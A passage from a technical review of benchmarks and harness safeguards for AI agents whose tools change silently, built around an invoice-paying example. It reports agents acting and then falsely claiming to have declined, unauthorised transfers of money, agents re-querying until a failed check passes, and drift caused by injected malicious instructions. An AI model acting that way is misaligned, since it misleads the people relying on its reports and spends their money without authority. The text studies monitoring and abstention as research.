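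Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts fails the second task in every pair, and one that always refuses fails the first, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability p gets both right with probability p · (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

If a task involves changing something, the agent has to pass two checks. The log of tool calls must show that it took or withheld the critical action as required, and a language model must judge that its final message matches. An agent that stops without explanation doesn't count as abstaining.

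Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired accuracy, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Across all models, mean accuracy was 80.6% on tasks where the agent should act and 59.1% on tasks where it should abstain. Gemini scored 90.5% on the action tasks and 65.4% on the abstention tasks. Opus scored 76.5% and 79.0%, and was the only model that did better on abstention tasks than on action tasks.

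Two of the benchmark's eight scenarios resemble an upstream change:

| Scenario | Average paired accuracy | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 56% | GPT-5.5, 76.1% | DeepSeek V3.2, 25.1% |
| Sources conflict | 28% | Claude Opus 4.7, 40.0% | GPT-5.1, 15.4% |

Conflicting sources were the hardest scenario. In one task, the user asks the agent to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing based on it. The file's metadata lists the version as 2024, but the registry lists 2025, so the agent should stop. The invoice agent would face a similar conflict if a flagged invoice had no matching delivery record.

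Opus 4.7 abstained in 52.5% of the conflicting-source tasks whose counterpart it had completed correctly, the highest rate of any model. In the invoice example, the redefined flag leads the agent to accept about 30 invoices a month that it shouldn't pay. If delivery records contradicted the flag on all 30 and the agent abstained at this rate, it would still pay about 14 of them, or roughly €7,000. The calculation is only illustrative. Each model ran each task once and each scenario has only 30 to 39 pairs, so chance alone could move a model's score in a scenario by well over 10 points.

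Looking up more information would not have prevented most of these failures. In scenarios where the reason to stop emerges during the task, 74% of the failures to abstain occurred after the agent had received the result that should have stopped it.

Agents were also no more careful when a task called for an action that would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

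Liu and colleagues sorted the runs in which the agent should have abstained by what it did and what it told the user:

| Critical action | Final message | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Declined or asked | 59.9% |
| Withheld | Did not decline | 17.8% |
| Not withheld | Did not decline | 19.7% |
| Not withheld | Claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

(For tasks that only ask for information, there is no critical action to withhold, so the final message decides the outcome.)

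The last row is small but includes some of the most harmful behaviour. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In about one in ten of the relevant runs on tasks that change something, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acted and then claimed to have declined. If the action was a transfer, a buyer who relied on the agent's final message would believe that no money had left the account. Both models also made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

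The runs in the second row caused no harm, but they would still be a problem in practice. If an agent leaves an invoice unpaid without telling anyone, no clerk will know to look at it.

### Changed interfaces

An agent can also make mistakes when a tool's names, parameters or descriptions change but its purpose does not. *MCPEvol-Bench* measured how well 12 models completed 201 tasks using tools from 123 MCP servers. A language model modified the servers' code in several rounds of changes meant to preserve the original functions. Another language model graded the agents' work from 1 to 10.

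| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

Llama's score was stable but low from the start, so its stability doesn't mean that it adapted well. For the other three models in the table, planning errors and errors in interpreting tool results each rose by about 35%. Invalid calls and poor choices of tool did not increase significantly.

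Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 points on average, rewriting a description lowered it by 0.81, and removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original description, it searched by city and found all the trains. The new description mentioned that a separate tool could supply station codes, so the agent looked up the codes and searched only one pair of stations. Every call succeeded, but the list was incomplete.

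These agents read the new descriptions at the start of each task, so their lower scores don't measure whether an agent notices a change while working. The comparison may also favour the original servers, because the researchers wrote the tasks for them and kept only tasks that agents could complete there. In a further test on real past versions of 50 servers, the same three leading models scored 4% to 12% lower on the older versions than on the current ones, which fits this explanation.

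Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a smaller effect with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. On 300 test cases based on conversations, outdated examples in the tool description lowered its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and renamed parameters lowered it by 0.7. Adding one similar tool to the list lowered it by 4.7 points. On a separate set of 200 test cases with heavier changes, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

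Ordinary code could easily catch most of these mistakes. Of the 67 examples that Qwen answered correctly before the changes and incorrectly afterwards, 65 involved a call that was invalid or incomplete under the current schema. When the harness described the fault to the model and let it try again, the model corrected 52 of the 67. A second attempt without that description helped very little. The same check would not catch the redefined flag, because both the agent's request and the response are valid.

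### Repairs after a change in behaviour

Of these studies, *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a meaning change. It asked models to repair small programs after 60 documented changes to the programming language Python, the JavaScript runtime Node.js and the database SQLite. Some changes are silent. For example, Python's sum function now returns a slightly more accurate total, which may no longer match the totals in a company's stored accounts. The models received the relevant release notes, so they didn't have to discover that something had changed.

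In the main experiment, models could build each repair from a menu of code fragments or abstain. The harness ran each repair on typical inputs and accepted it if it met the stated requirements on those inputs. Hidden tests then checked whether the repair was correct. In a second version, the model and the harness also had one unusual input, which a researcher had written from the release note to expose the change. The table counts wrong repairs in 456 attempts per model and condition.

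| Model | Wrong repairs accepted with no check | With typical inputs | With one unusual input added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 45 | 22 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 182 | 98 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 111 | 71 | 8 |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 97 | 49 | 7 |

The extra input reduced the number of wrong repairs but not the number of correct ones, though for GPT-5.6-luna the reduction could be due to chance. Models that wrote their own test inputs also had fewer wrong repairs accepted, but none of those reductions was statistically significant.

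Stronger models may make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to catch. In a further test, models wrote whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran without errors on typical inputs, the unusual input cut the share accepted from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. The GPT-5.6-luna result is tentative because that model wrote few wrong programs.

A test invoice for goods nobody ordered would serve the same purpose for the buyer. But the buyer has to suspect that the rule for setting the flag has changed. The researchers learned of a possible change from release notes, and the platform may not publish any.

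### What the benchmarks reward

Most of these studies would count an agent as failing to finish the task if it stopped to ask a clerk about a suspicious invoice, even though the buyer may want it to do that.

| Study | Models tested | Does correct abstention earn credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (AgentAbstain) | 17, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes, in half of the tasks |
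| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.6-luna and three open models | Yes, as a safe outcome separate from a correct repair |
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 | No, but noticing has its own score |
| Sun and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 | No |
| Liu and colleagues (MCPEvol-Bench) | 12, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | No, only task completion and planning |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3.5-9B | No |
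| Li and colleagues | Five, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | No |

A developer who chooses between agents only by completion scores may therefore favour those that carry on regardless. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, whose work Liu and colleagues summarise, argue that such evaluations bias agents towards compliance. They propose a checkpoint that blocks a tool call when the agent lacks a clear instruction, adequate verification or the authority to act, and they test it on 144 scenarios. Luo, Wen and Wang, whose study appears in the same summary, alter existing web, terminal and question-answering tasks so that some become impossible, then measure whether and how quickly agents stop.

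Models that are better at completing tasks aren't reliably better at abstaining. In AgentAbstain, models that completed one task in a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points, but newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting and worse at abstaining than earlier ones. These results date from the first half of 2026, and the mixed trends give little basis for predicting how later models would behave. A buyer who switches to a newer model would need to test it both on invoices it should pay and on nearly identical ones it should not.

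## Checks on tools that do not rely on the model's judgement

Agents often miss wrong results and often carry on after noticing them, so an operator may prefer to put some of the checks in the harness. Ordinary code can compare a tool's description with a stored copy before a call, then compare the result with what a working tool would return. These checks catch many silent changes, but few would catch the redefined `approved` flag.

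### Checks before a call

The simplest protection is to keep using the old version of a tool. If a provider offers numbered versions of an API or dated versions of a hosted model, the operator can request one by name, and a new release won't reach the agent until someone has tested it. Pinning a version holds constant only what the provider ties to the version number. If the platform applies its new approval rule to every incoming invoice, the flag changes meaning in all versions of the API at once. Model Context Protocol requires every MCP request to carry a version number, but that number identifies the protocol, not the tool.

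The harness can also store a fingerprint of each tool, a short code computed from its name, description and schemas. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the fingerprint. The harness recomputes it whenever it fetches the tool list. If a tool's fingerprint has changed, the harness blocks the tool until an engineer has read the new text. It should fetch the list with the same credentials each time, because Model Context Protocol lets a server show different tools to callers with different permissions. This check would have flagged the rewritten description that led an agent to search only one pair of railway stations. It would also flag every corrected spelling mistake, so an operator with dozens of tools would have many harmless edits to read.

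The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification dated 28 July 2026 lets a client, the program that connects the agent to a server, ask for a notice whenever the list of tools changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server must not send the notice to a client that hasn't asked for it. The server can also state how long a client may reuse a stored list. In one of the specification's examples, that time is five minutes, and a change notice makes the client discard the stored list at once. A client that never asked for notices could work from an outdated list until the five minutes are up.

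Notices of tool changes can fail because the server doesn't send them or the client doesn't act on them. In Model Context Protocol's official Python toolkit, the server's own code calls a function to send the notice, so a careless provider may leave that call out. In a forum thread called *MCP*, users of the code editor Cursor report that the editor did not act on such notices during a session.

Neither a fingerprint nor a notice helps if the provider changes a tool's behaviour but not its description. The invoice platform might do this carelessly, and a malicious provider might do it on purpose. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients must distrust annotations describing a tool's behaviour unless they trust the server. An unchanged description from an untrusted server is equally weak evidence that the tool still behaves as it did before.

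### Validation against published rules

The harness can check a call against the tool's published schema before sending it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added such a check and let the model correct invalid calls, which raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy with changed interfaces from 71.7% to 81.3% on one set of test cases and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another. The corrections used a third to a half more tokens, and the researchers saw none that broke a correct call.

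A validator can enforce only rules that the provider publishes in machine-readable form, such as a list of allowed values or a numeric limit. In the *SilentProbe* study, Li, Ye and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions and found that only 15.2% had such a rule. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in a sentence meant for human readers.

Researchers tested live commercial services from 27 vendors with slightly wrong parameter values. For each parameter, they compared three calls: one without the parameter, one with a valid value, and one with an altered value. If the altered call returned the same records as the call without the parameter, the server had ignored the value. If it returned nothing while the valid call returned records, the server had treated the unfamiliar value as a search with no matches. All 111 bad values produced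 an error when the rule for valid values was machine-readable, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the rule was only in prose.

This contrast is little evidence of how careful the vendors are, because Li, Ye and colleagues reached all of them through one intermediary, Monid, whose validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached the vendor. (The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid.) The contrast still suggests that a buyer's own harness could turn many silent failures into explicit errors wherever the provider publishes a proper schema.

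Published lists of accepted values also help the model choose the right one. One people-search service accepted at least 17 department names, but its description gave only the example "executive". Twelve models failed on all 88 attempts to search by department. When the researchers added the accepted names to the schema, none of 89 attempts failed. Without the list, agents couldn't repair the problem. They tried another value in 11 of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, and never found one that worked.

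A tool call can be valid but still request the wrong thing. A car-search service described its condition field as "used or new", although the field also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" all 23 times and received plausible lists of the wrong cars. Li, Ye and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade and note that their three-call comparison can't detect it, because the server did exactly what the call requested.

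### The count identity

Checks on results test what a tool did, regardless of its documentation. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a harness based on such checks. Its main check applies to searches that return a count.

Suppose a search has k conditions, C₁ to C_k, and N is the count that the API returns. Every record that meets the first k − 1 conditions either meets C_k or doesn't, and no record does both. The two groups must therefore add up:

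N(C₁ ∧ … ∧ C_k) + N(C₁ ∧ … ∧ C_{k−1} ∧ ¬C_k) = N(C₁ ∧ … ∧ C_{k−1}),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The agent's own query supplies the first count, and the harness sends two more queries to get the others. It repeats the test with each condition in the last position, which takes 2k extra queries in all.

Suppose the platform holds 200 invoices from a supplier called Nordbau. Of these, 30 are unpaid, and 10 of the paid ones are in dispute. The agent runs a query to find how many Nordbau invoices are unpaid.

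| What the server does | Unpaid | Not unpaid | All Nordbau invoices | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 30 | 170 | 200 | Holds |
| Ignores the payment condition | 200 | 200 | 200 | Fails |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Fails |
| Counts disputed invoices as unpaid | 40 | 160 | 200 | Holds |

In the last row, the agent gets a wrong answer, but the check passes because the server makes the same mistake in both queries.

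The identity can also fail when the count is right. If five invoices have no payment status, the server may leave them out of both groups, which then add up to 195 (30 + 165) instead of 200. The identity also fails if a new invoice arrives between two queries. Dip and colleagues found that it held on all 25 live queries they tried, a small sample.

When a tool returns a list, SilentGuard also checks that every record meets the filter and that none appears twice. Another check changes the filter's value and sends the query again. If the count stays the same, the server has probably ignored the filter.

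The last check proved useful when the researchers probed the 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one plausible misspelling of a filter's name and returned the unfiltered count. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Changing the filter's value exposed 26 of the 28 ignored misspellings. Six APIs cut a page of results short without returning an error, and three dropped a filter when its value contained a typo.

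### Rules learned from past responses

Many tools have no such identity. Dip and colleagues classified 84 operations in 13 public APIs and found that all 43 searches and lists allowed an exact check, but only 5 of the 16 single-record lookups did, and these lookups are most of what the invoice agent does.

For these tools, the harness can learn rules from responses collected while the tool worked. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) accepts a rule only if it held in all of these responses and enough of them support it. For instance, it treats a number as always positive after three positive samples, and a field as having a fixed set of values after four samples with at most eight different values. Other rules require that a response repeat the request's identifier, that two amounts keep a fixed relation, or that one date never precede another. For invoices, the harness might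 learn that amounts are positive and that the due date never comes before the invoice date.

If an identity fails even though its assumptions hold, at least one of the counts is wrong. A rule learned from past responses, however, may fail only because those responses were too few or too similar. For example, if every past invoice was in euros, the first one in Swiss francs breaks a rule.

In SilentGuard, the harness withholds any result that fails an exact check, because it estimates the false-alarm rate of such a check as zero. For a learned rule that held on n clean examples, it estimates the rate as 1/(n + 2). It withholds a result that breaks the rule only if this rate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 examples, and otherwise attaches a warning. None of the learned rules in the experiments had enough examples, so results that failed only a learned rule received warnings.

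### Warning the agent or withholding the value

The main experiment asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the server had one of six silent faults on every call, so repeating a query didn't help. Dip and colleagues tested seven open models and later added three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The table shows the share of faulty runs that ended in a wrong count.

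| What the harness did when the check failed | Open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warned, and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

The open models did register the warning. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. They gave the number anyway, apparently because nobody had told them they could decline. Permission to abstain helped much more, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across the seven open models.

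Before withholding a count that fails a check, SilentGuard repeats the call once. If the count fails again, the harness deletes the number from the response and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count can't be determined. The harness also rejects any final answer that reports a count that never passed a check. After two rejections, it answers "cannot be determined" on the agent's behalf.

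Deleting the failed count matters, because a version that left it visible and only inspected the final answer produced 8.8% wrong answers with the open models and about 34% with the GPT-5.6 models. In the open models' logs, agents sent new queries until one happened to pass.

Another comparison separates the effect of the extra evidence from the effect of the power to block. A language model judged each result with or without the extra queries from the count check. Its verdict either went to the agent as advice or made the harness block the result.

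| What the judge had | Verdict as advice | Verdict blocks the result |
|---|---|---|
| The result alone | 71.7% wrong | 70.8% wrong |
| The result and the extra queries | 71.2% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

Blocking has almost no effect without evidence, since a wrong count looks like any other number. Providing evidence without blocking also has little effect, at least with these open models, though some models do act on evidence, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when given a plain warning.

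But warnings made the three GPT-5.6 models worse at fault-free tasks. They answered 92.1% of those correctly with no check, 71.8% with warnings, and 98.1% when the harness withheld failed counts. Telling the models to run the count check themselves cut wrong answers to 4.5%, but they then answered only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly. These figures deserve some caution because the GPT-5.6 runs came after the planned experiments, without written predictions, and took place on the internal platform of the drug company Genentech, which doesn't release the logs.

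If a quarter of the tasks are faulty, the open models with SilentGuard answer 67% of all tasks (coverage) and get 3.3% of those wrong (selective risk). Without it, they answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. Out of 100 tasks, SilentGuard leaves about 2.2 wrong answers, and only about 0.4 of those come from the 25 faulty tasks. The rest are ordinary mistakes that the agent makes when the tool works. The 3.3% is an average measured on one mix of faults, so it is not a formal guarantee of the error rate.

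### Limits of withholding

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers almost entirely by abstaining. In the faulty runs, the open models' share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and 95.8% of the runs ended without a count. That suits a buyer who would rather have a clerk check an invoice than pay it wrongly, but it would be much less useful to someone who needs the number today.

The 1.7% also applies to faults that the count identity can catch. After finalising the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault and ran the harness on 216 tasks without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All 53 remaining wrong answers came from faults that kept the identity true. In one of these faults, the server matched word stems and so counted records that only resembled the search term, much as the platform above counted disputed invoices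 as unpaid. A provider who knows about the check can also defeat it by returning false counts that add up.

Repairing the count automatically was worse on these new faults. A version that recounted using a different method gave more correct answers (79 instead of 41) but also more wrong ones (102 instead of 53), and it marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified.

On real APIs, most of SilentGuard's benefit came from rejecting parameters that the API doesn't publish. The researchers gave agents documentation for nine public APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. The open models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs without a guard and 21.3% with SilentGuard, while correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Rejecting unpublished parameters alone reduced wrong counts to 21.0%. Here the agents recovered instead of abstaining, probably because the rejection listed the valid names. Li, Ye and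 colleagues similarly observed that Monid's validator always named the legal values, whereas the vendors' own rejections indicated only that the input was invalid, so an agent would have to guess the correct value.

A parameter check can't help when a parameter's name is right but its value is wrong. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong despite the parameter check. The full SilentGuard cut the share of wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of the answers were correct.

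Sending every call twice works better than SilentGuard for faults that disappear quickly. On ToolMaze workflows where a tool failed only once, it raised task success to 60.4%, against 47.6% with SilentGuard. But it also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, which makes it a poor choice for an agent that pays invoices.

### When a warning is enough

Panthi and Abdelfattah got much better results from warnings. Their monitor leaves the suspect result in place and adds a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools that could do the same step. The agent may ignore the note. On 80 difficult ToolMaze workflows with silent faults, four models completed 10.9% without the monitor and 28.1% with it. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, went from 5 completed workflows to 20.

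The list of tools accounts for the gain. When the researchers removed the list but kept the warning, completion fell to its level without a monitor. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. A more detailed description of the fault made no measurable difference.

This helps to explain why the same monitor did so little in the SilentGuard experiment, where it left 72.2% of counts wrong. Only 3.5% of the faulty runs there triggered its learned rules, because a wrong count is still a positive number of the right type. Agents that got a warning, from whichever check, mostly had to go back to the same faulty catalogue, whereas agents on ToolMaze could switch to another tool. The two studies also measure different things. An agent that finishes 28% of its tasks may still give many wrong answers in the other 72%.

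The monitor's gains depended on the fault. In a simulated shop, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's task completion rate by 28 percentage points when the fault was an impossible order status, but not at all when two amounts failed to add up. The agent completed most tasks with mismatched amounts despite the fault. In a test on simulated phone and web apps, the monitor raised an alarm in all 32 faulty runs, but the agent completed 25 of the 32 tasks with or without it. Warnings did some harm on fault-free tasks. Across 114 pairs of fault-free runs, five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it.

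The monitor did worse on faults that Panthi and Abdelfattah had not designed around their own rules. They tested it on eight types of fault from a published account of incidents in a working system, and it detected about 46% of the faults. It caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. They also excluded malicious tools from the study, so the results don't show whether the monitor would catch a provider who writes responses to satisfy the rules.

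### What could reveal the redefined flag

The redefined `approved` flag passes every check described so far. The tool's name, description and schema stay the same, so the fingerprint matches and no notice is due. The agent's requests are valid. The flag is still either true or false, which satisfies any rule learned from past invoices. The count identity also holds, because flagging 60 more invoices raises the flagged count by 60, lowers the unflagged count by 60 and leaves the total unchanged. An exact check like this tests whether the platform applies its rule consistently, which it still does. To detect the change, the buyer needs a check that depends on the flag's old meaning.

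One possible check compares two systems. Under the old rule, an employee had checked every flagged invoice. If employees record these checks in a log that the buyer keeps, every flagged invoice must appear in that log. Suppose the agent accepts 600 flagged invoices in a month and the log contains only 540 of them. The platform has flagged the other 60 by itself, and the harness can hold each of them back before payment. This check would catch the change on the first affected invoice. It would also make the flag redundant, because the agent could rely on the log, which the buyer controls, instead of the flag, which the buyer doesn't.

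If the only record of the checks is on the platform, the buyer can compare invoices with its own orders and deliveries. The harness would allow a payment only if the goods arrived and no earlier invoice covered the same delivery. In the running example, about 30 of the 600 accepted invoices were approved automatically but shouldn't be paid. If delivery records exposed 27 of them, the buyer would avoid losing €13,500 a month. If staff entered 2% of deliveries late, the harness would also hold back about 11 of the roughly 565 correct invoices, at a cost of €110. Services are harder to check this way, because a consultant's invoice has no delivery note.

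A test invoice for goods nobody ordered checks the rule itself, because it should come back without the flag. The harness needs a list of the test invoices so that it never pays one. If an employee approved a test invoice by mistake, that would cause a false alarm, though the buyer would probably want to know about the mistake too.

The test can reveal the new rule only if the rule applies to the supplier account used. The platform approves invoices automatically for some suppliers, so a test account registered last week may get the old treatment. If the new rule covers one supplier in ten, the buyer must test through 29 randomly chosen suppliers to have about a 95% chance of detecting it. Those suppliers would have to cooperate, and the buyer would have to repeat the tests because the platform could change the rule the day after a test finds nothing.

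Someone also has to think of the right test. In Chen and colleagues' study of program repairs, a check on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of all possible wrong repairs, and adding one unusual input cut this to 6.5%. Three inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, which had only the release note and the stated requirements, did almost as well, at 7.0%. Two weaker models that wrote inputs in a later stage did not pass the planned tests. A buyer could have a capable model draft test invoices whenever the platform publishes a release note. If the platform publishes nothing, the buyer can start from the assumptions that make a payment safe, such as "an employee has checked this invoice", and build tests that would fail if those assumptions were false.

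## Where in a task to halt, and how to resume

After an alarm or a failed check, someone still has to decide which step the agent should stop at, what happens to work it has begun, and when it may start again. These decisions matter more in long tasks, where one changed data feed can spoil many steps at once.

### Errors across many steps

If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

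1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

This multiplication assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but a changed feed can cause errors at many steps at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the feed has changed, that half the steps are wrong if it has, and that none are wrong otherwise. Each step still has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the average task still contains 0.2 errors. But only about 2% of tasks now contain any error, and those contain ten on average. The per-step error rate is the same in both cases, so the buyer can't use it to tell which kind of risk they face.

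The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, here 20%, whether or not the errors are related. The sum is much larger if the operator adds certified bounds instead, because joint 95% confidence over 20 steps requires δ = 0.0025 for each step. With 6 errors in 600 accepted cases per step, each bound is then about 2.8%, and the bound for the whole task is 55%.

Labelling whole tasks gives a tighter bound. Suppose the operator counts a task as wrong if any step was wrong, and finds 108 wrong tasks among 600. The 95% upper bound on the share of wrong tasks is then about 21%, from the same 12,000 labelled steps. This certificate also covers early mistakes that lead to later ones, as long as they occur as often as in the calibration data. Neither certificate remains valid after the feed changes.

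### When an alarm justifies a handover

Suppose a wrong payment costs €1,000, and handing an invoice to a clerk who always decides correctly costs €20. The agent's error rate is 1% if `approved` has its old meaning and 50% if the meaning has changed. If π is the probability of a change, the average loss from paying is

€1,000 · [(1 − π) · 1% + π · 50%] = €10 + €490 · π.

This exceeds €20 when π is above about 2% (10/490). If the clerk is wrong on 2% of invoices, a handover costs €40 in total and the threshold for π rises to about 6%. A clerk who relies on the same flag would make the same errors, so a handover would never be worth its cost.

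The 50% applies only to suppliers covered by the new rule. If the buyer doesn't know which suppliers those are, the relevant figure is the 5.9% error rate across all accepted invoices, and the threshold is about 20%.

The probability of a change depends on the alarm and on how common such changes are. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rule has changed. The audit of 100 payments raises an alarm 85% of the time after the change and 1.8% of the time without one. After an alarm, the probability of a change is

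0.01 · 0.85 / (0.01 · 0.85 + 0.99 · 0.018) ≈ 32%.

This justifies handing over every invoice until someone finds the cause. If such changes were ten times rarer, the same alarm would mean only a 4.5% chance that one had occurred. In that case, the buyer should hold back invoices from suppliers that a new rule would probably cover and let the other payments continue.

### Checks before the first payment

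*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an escalation rule under which an agent defers whenever the chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Taken literally, the rule would send every payment to a clerk because payments are irreversible, leaving the invoice agent with zero coverage. The buyer could instead compare expected losses, as above, or make payments reversible by scheduling them for the next day. Either way, the check has to happen before the money leaves the buyer's account.

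When an agent has many payments to make, checking a few first can prevent mistakes in the rest. Suppose the agent is about to pay 20 flagged invoices, all from suppliers that a new rule would cover. The clerk could check four first. If all four should be paid, the agent pays the other 16; otherwise, the clerk takes over. The table gives the expected cost of each policy.

| Policy | Flag unchanged | Flag changed |
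|---|---|---|
| Pay all 20 | €200 | €10,000 |
| Hand over all 20 | €400 | €400 |
| Check 4 first | €246 | €880 |

Checking four of the 20 invoices first is cheapest when the probability of a change is between about 0.5% and 24%. The check works because a change affects all the invoices. If every error had its own cause, finding four faulty invoices would be little evidence about the other 16.

### Waiting for more evidence

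An agent also gathers evidence as it works, so deferring at the start may be premature. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the timing as an optimal-stopping problem, meaning a choice at each step between stopping and paying for more information. A small model works through up to T steps and may hand the task to a stronger model at any of them. After step t, B_t is the probability that the small model's finished answer will be right. Signals such as the uncertainty of its next word update this probability:

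log(B_t / (1 − B_t)) = log(B₀ / (1 − B₀)) + Σ λ(e_s), with the sum running from s = 1 to t.

Here e_s is the signal at step s, and λ is a function learned from past tasks with known outcomes. Let κ be the cost of a step, γ the cost of deferring, L the loss from a wrong answer, and q the stronger model's chance of being right. Deferring now is cheaper than finishing the task when

B_t < q − γ/L + (T − t) · κ/L.

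With q = 1 and no steps left, this is Chow's rule.

This simple rule ignores the option of taking one more step and then deciding. To include it, Shaikh computes the lowest expected cost V_t(b), where b is the current value of B_t, by working backwards from the last step:

V_t(b) = min{γ + (1 − q) · L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1}) | B_t = b]}.

The first term is the loss from deferring now, and the second is the loss from continuing for another step. The optimal policy is still a threshold on B_t, but the threshold varies from step to step.

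Shaikh simulated tasks of 40 steps in which the small model was right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. The simple rule deferred 68% of tasks, including 62% at the first step, and reached 93.4% accuracy. The optimal rule waited for more evidence, deferred only 40%, and reached 96.0%. A well-chosen constant threshold reached 95.8% with the same amount of computing. These accuracies exceed the stronger model's 90% partly because the simulation assumes the stronger model is equally reliable on easy and hard tasks.

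The rule fails when the signals are misleading. Shaikh took some tasks that the small model would get wrong and gave them the same signals as tasks it would get right. When 30% of the failures had these misleading signals, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and deferrals fell from 47% to 37%. The redefined flag has the same effect, because the agent stays confident about invoices it should not pay.

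A test with real models used 257 programming tasks and two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Deferring to the larger model partway through a task gave about the same accuracy, 75%, as letting the smaller model finish before deciding whether to defer, and generated 30% fewer tokens. That figure counts tokens from both models equally, without adjusting for the greater expense of running the larger one. The test used only a constant threshold, so nobody has yet shown that the optimal-stopping rule helps real models.

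In this model, a wrong answer does harm only at the end, so waiting is relatively safe. For the invoice agent, T, the last step, should therefore be the one just before payment.

### Work half done

If an agent halts after paying 7 of 20 invoices and later restarts from the beginning, it may pay those seven again. Deleting the agent's message history doesn't reverse the payments, so the harness needs its own record of which ones were completed.

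El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, built a system that chooses between a rollback and a handover. It deals with agents that have drifted from their task, for example after reading a malicious instruction. An outside detector supplies the step where the drift seems to have begun. A small language model, trained by reinforcement learning for all of the roles below, then works backwards from that step:

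1. Decide whether the step fits the task. If it does, go to the previous step.
2. If it doesn't, list the changes the agent made to outside systems in that step.
3. Identify the applications involved and fetch their documentation.
4. Sort the changes into reversible and irreversible ones, then go to the previous step.
5. After several steps in a row that fit the task, choose between rolling back the message history and sending a report to a human.

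If the agent has only read data, the system rolls it back and lets it try again. If the cause of the problem is still present, such as a malicious email that the agent will open again, the system also adds a warning. If the agent has completed any change, even a reversible one, the system hands the case to a human because it can't yet undo changes itself.

El Hamraoui and colleagues tested the rollback on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications. Without recovery, the agents completed none of the tasks after the malicious instruction.

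| Agent and cause of drift | No drift | Drift, then recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, cause gone after rollback | 35.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o, cause still present | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, cause still present | 20.0% | 7.5% |

The weaker agent often failed to use the warning. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the differences are uncertain. The test didn't cover the choice between rollback and handover, because all the drifted steps only read data. As published, the algorithm inspects only the suspected step and earlier ones, so it could miss a payment made later.

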